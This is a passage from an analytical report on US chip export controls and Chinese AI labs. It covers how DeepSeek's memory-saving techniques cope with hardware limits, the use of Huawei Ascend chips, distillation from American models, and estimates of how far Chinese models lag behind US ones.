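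Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first export rules, which limited how fast a processor could exchange data with others. It slowed the H100's connections to other chips but didn't reduce its arithmetic speed. The US government banned exports of the H800 to China a year later. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, and its engineers worked around the slow connections by sending each token to processors in at most four servers and by reserving part of every chip to manage traffic. V3 is therefore good evidence that a skilled team can cope with slow connections, but not that it can cope with slow memory, because the H800's high-bandwidth memory was as fast as the H100's.

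### How DeepSeek's methods save memory

DeepSeek's best-known technique shrinks the key-value cache, which a model rereads for every token it writes. In the standard design, each layer keeps two vectors per token for each of its attention heads, the parts that look up earlier text. V3 has 61 layers with 128 heads, and each vector has 128 numbers of two bytes:

2 × 128 × 128 × 61 × 2 bytes ≈ 4 million bytes per token

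DeepSeek instead trains the model to compress all of a layer's vectors into 512 numbers, plus 64 that record the token's position:

(512 + 64) × 61 × 2 bytes ≈ 70,000 bytes per token

DeepSeek-V3's cache takes up 57 times less memory than it would if each attention head stored its own vectors. The saving over other modern models is smaller because most already let several heads share one set of vectors. Llama 3 70B needs about 328,000 bytes per token, nearly five times as much as V3. For a text of 131,072 tokens, Llama's cache takes up 42.9 GB and V3's would take up about 9.2 GB. The processor has to do extra arithmetic to use V3's compressed vectors, but this is worthwhile when it would otherwise wait for memory.

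V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model, with 671 billion weights of which it uses 37 billion for each token. In every such layer, the model picks 8 of 256 small networks, the experts. At one byte per weight, V3 still fills 671 GB, so it needs at least six processors with 128 GB each. The saving in memory traffic shrinks when many people use the model together, because they need different experts. If 43 users' tokens chose at random, they would between them use about three-quarters of the experts in a layer:

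1 − (1 − 8 ÷ 256)^43 ≈ 0.74

An operator benefits more from the design by spreading the experts over many processors, so that each processor holds a few experts and applies them to tokens from many users. This again requires good connections between the processors.

DeepSeek trained V3 with most of its multiplications in 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit, which halves the data to move and doubles the H800's arithmetic speed. Eight bits can represent few distinct values, so one unusually large number can cause all the others in its group to be rounded to nearly zero. DeepSeek reduced this error by giving each small block of numbers its own scale and adding up the results at higher precision. In its tests, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of that of a 16-bit run.

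In 2025, DeepSeek added sparse attention to V3.2. A small component that uses little compute scores all the earlier tokens, and the model then reads the cache for only the 2,048 highest-scoring ones. With 128,000 tokens of text, it reads about 1.6% of the main cache.

| Method | Memory needed | Memory traffic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed cache | less | less | somewhat more |
| Mixture of experts | more, for equal quality | less | less |
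| 8-bit numbers | less | less | faster |
| Sparse attention | about the same | less, for long texts | less, for long texts |

All four reduce memory traffic, so they suit a country whose processors have slow memory. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology, described similar methods to a US House committee in April 2026, including the linear attention in Moonshot's Kimi models. Linear attention replaces most of the growing cache with a fixed-size summary.

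The controls alone do not explain these inventions. DeepSeek introduced its compressed cache in May 2024, when Chinese companies could still buy H20s and foreign HBM, and American companies also use mixture-of-experts models and low-precision arithmetic because they save money. The methods do not give DeepSeek a lasting advantage over better-equipped rivals, who can read its papers and use the same methods on more hardware.

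### Ascend for training and for serving users

The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend processors for R1's successor. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on them. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept the Ascends for serving users, and the model came out late.

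Training is harder to move to a new processor than serving users, because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks. One faulty chip can stall the rest, and a small numerical error can spoil the model before anyone notices. The processors that serve users work in separate groups, and the operator can restart a group that fails. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer training on Western chips for at least the next few years.

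Serving has since gone much better. According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. DeepSeek also published the code it uses.

It is less clear whether Chinese companies can now train leading models on domestic hardware. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines leaked remarks by Liang about Huawei's systems and a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic accelerators. If each accelerator matched a 910C, the cluster could repeat V3's training of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations in ten days, even at 10% of its top speed. Meituan's claim therefore depends on whether the software and the connections between accelerators worked reliably.

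### Why the lag is so short

The ten months that a sevenfold shortage predicts come from the growth rate in the Google DeepMind paper described earlier:

log 7 ÷ log 11 ≈ 0.81 years ≈ 10 months

This estimate assumes equally good methods on both sides. It is close to the gap of eight to ten months on private benchmarks and slightly above Wang's estimate that American laboratories lead by six to nine months. By those measures, Chinese models are about as far behind as their computing power would lead one to expect. The gap of two to four months on public indices needs an explanation. So does the position of individual companies, since a laboratory with a twentieth of its rival's computing power should be about 15 months behind.

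Part of the answer may be that public benchmarks overstate the abilities of Chinese models. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and copies of the questions end up in training text. The measured lag differs by about four months between public and private benchmarks, though some of that difference could arise because private tests may cover skills in which closed models are stronger. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), thinks closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which a company that gives its weights away mostly doesn't receive. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with models they kept private. A comparison of public models would miss that part of the American lead.

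Chinese laboratories also learn from American models through distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This is cheap because the stronger model's owner has already paid for the trial and error. In DeepSeek's paper on R1, a model with 32 billion weights scored 47% on a mathematics test after its own large-scale reinforcement learning, and 73% when trained on R1's answers instead.

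Sources disagree about how much Chinese AI progress depends on training with answers from American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of it does, and that American firms also help supply training data. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on such answers, but *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes analysts who think efficiency also matters.

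The most useful estimate comes from DeepSeek, whose researchers in October 2026 put the gap at three to six months and thought it could widen to nine if distillation became impossible, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, as cited in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026). On that view, distillation shortens the gap by three to six months, about as much as having two to three times the computing power would. That would explain a large part of the difference between the expected and the measured lag. The figure is an informal guess about the worst case, though DeepSeek's researchers were well placed to make it.

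Anthropic and OpenAI have policed distillation much more aggressively since September. Chinese researchers say that the newest American models leave a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to accounts that look suspicious. If distillation has mattered as much as DeepSeek's researchers think, the lag should start to grow in the first half of 2027.

A shortage of computing power can also hurt a laboratory outside training runs. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim argues that export controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than any single model. A company can gather enough processors for one good training run and still have too few to serve millions of users or test many ideas. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that OpenAI could devote huge resources to research, while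 Alibaba used most of its own to meet customer demand. Benchmarks would not reflect this problem until the lack of experiments led to a weaker model.

Chinese laboratories that release open weights need fewer processors to serve users, because any company can download the models and run them on its own hardware. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes the large-scale use of American hardware outside China to run these models. The Chinese developer gains users without needing processors for them, but gives up much of the revenue that could have paid for more hardware.

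### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Chinese developers have said for years that they lack processors. The Institute for Progress quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek's paper on V3.2 attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to having used less computing power in training than the leading closed models. This statement carries particular weight because DeepSeek is admitting a specific weakness in its own product. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Chinese technology leaders were publicly lowering expectations of overtaking the United States.

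In August 2025, a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the curbs and that Chinese models rivalled American ones, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei has a commercial interest in this view because it sells the alternative to Nvidia's processors. Its customers, who have to train models on Huawei's processors, have been much less confident.

The better argument against the controls is that Chinese models' lag behind American ones has not clearly grown since early 2025. A steady lag suggests that the effective compute behind both has grown at about the same rate. But much of the growth on the Chinese side came from hardware that the controls did not yet cover. The Information reports that Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia processors through data centres outside China, and that these played a vital part in training Kimi K3.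 Kimi's short lag is therefore weak evidence that a Chinese laboratory can do without Nvidia.

Even without export controls, Chinese companies would have less computing power than American ones because they spend less. Kyle Chan attributes the shortage to both the controls and limited capital, noting that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, 4.5 times as much per year. If the two companies were typical of their countries, spending alone would account for more than seven of the expected ten months, and the controls would account for the rest. This probably understates the controls' effect, since Alibaba might spend more if it could buy better processors. It had the means to do so by late 2026, as its capital spending rose 60% in the July–September quarter, to $7.6 billion, according to *Chinese tech firms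 fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan Ho-him, 2026).

RAND concludes that the controls have substantially slowed Chinese AI despite late and leaky enforcement. The controls do seem to have slowed it, since laboratories with all the processors they need would not smuggle chips, rent computing power abroad or struggle with unfamiliar hardware. Up to late 2026, they have probably set Chinese laboratories back a few months at the frontier. The loss in services and experiments is probably larger, but nobody has measured it.

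The licence requirement for remote access to advanced chips, in force since 19 November 2026, should be harder for Chinese laboratories to cope with than earlier controls. Existing data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia have until about mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell processors in Indonesia. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion.

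If China lost all its rented capacity, the 2.2 million H100-equivalents in the table would fall to 1.2 million. At the same growth rate, that would immediately add about three months to the lag, and more later if domestic production did not replace the rented capacity China had expected to add in 2027. Moonshot would lose far more than average, and Huawei's customers far less. Experts quoted in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the restrictions to hurt in the short term and to give Beijing another reason to develop its own chips faster. Some companies may keep renting through intermediaries. If they cannot, and Chinese models are still only two to four months behind at the end of 2027, computing power will look much less important to the lag than these calculations assume.
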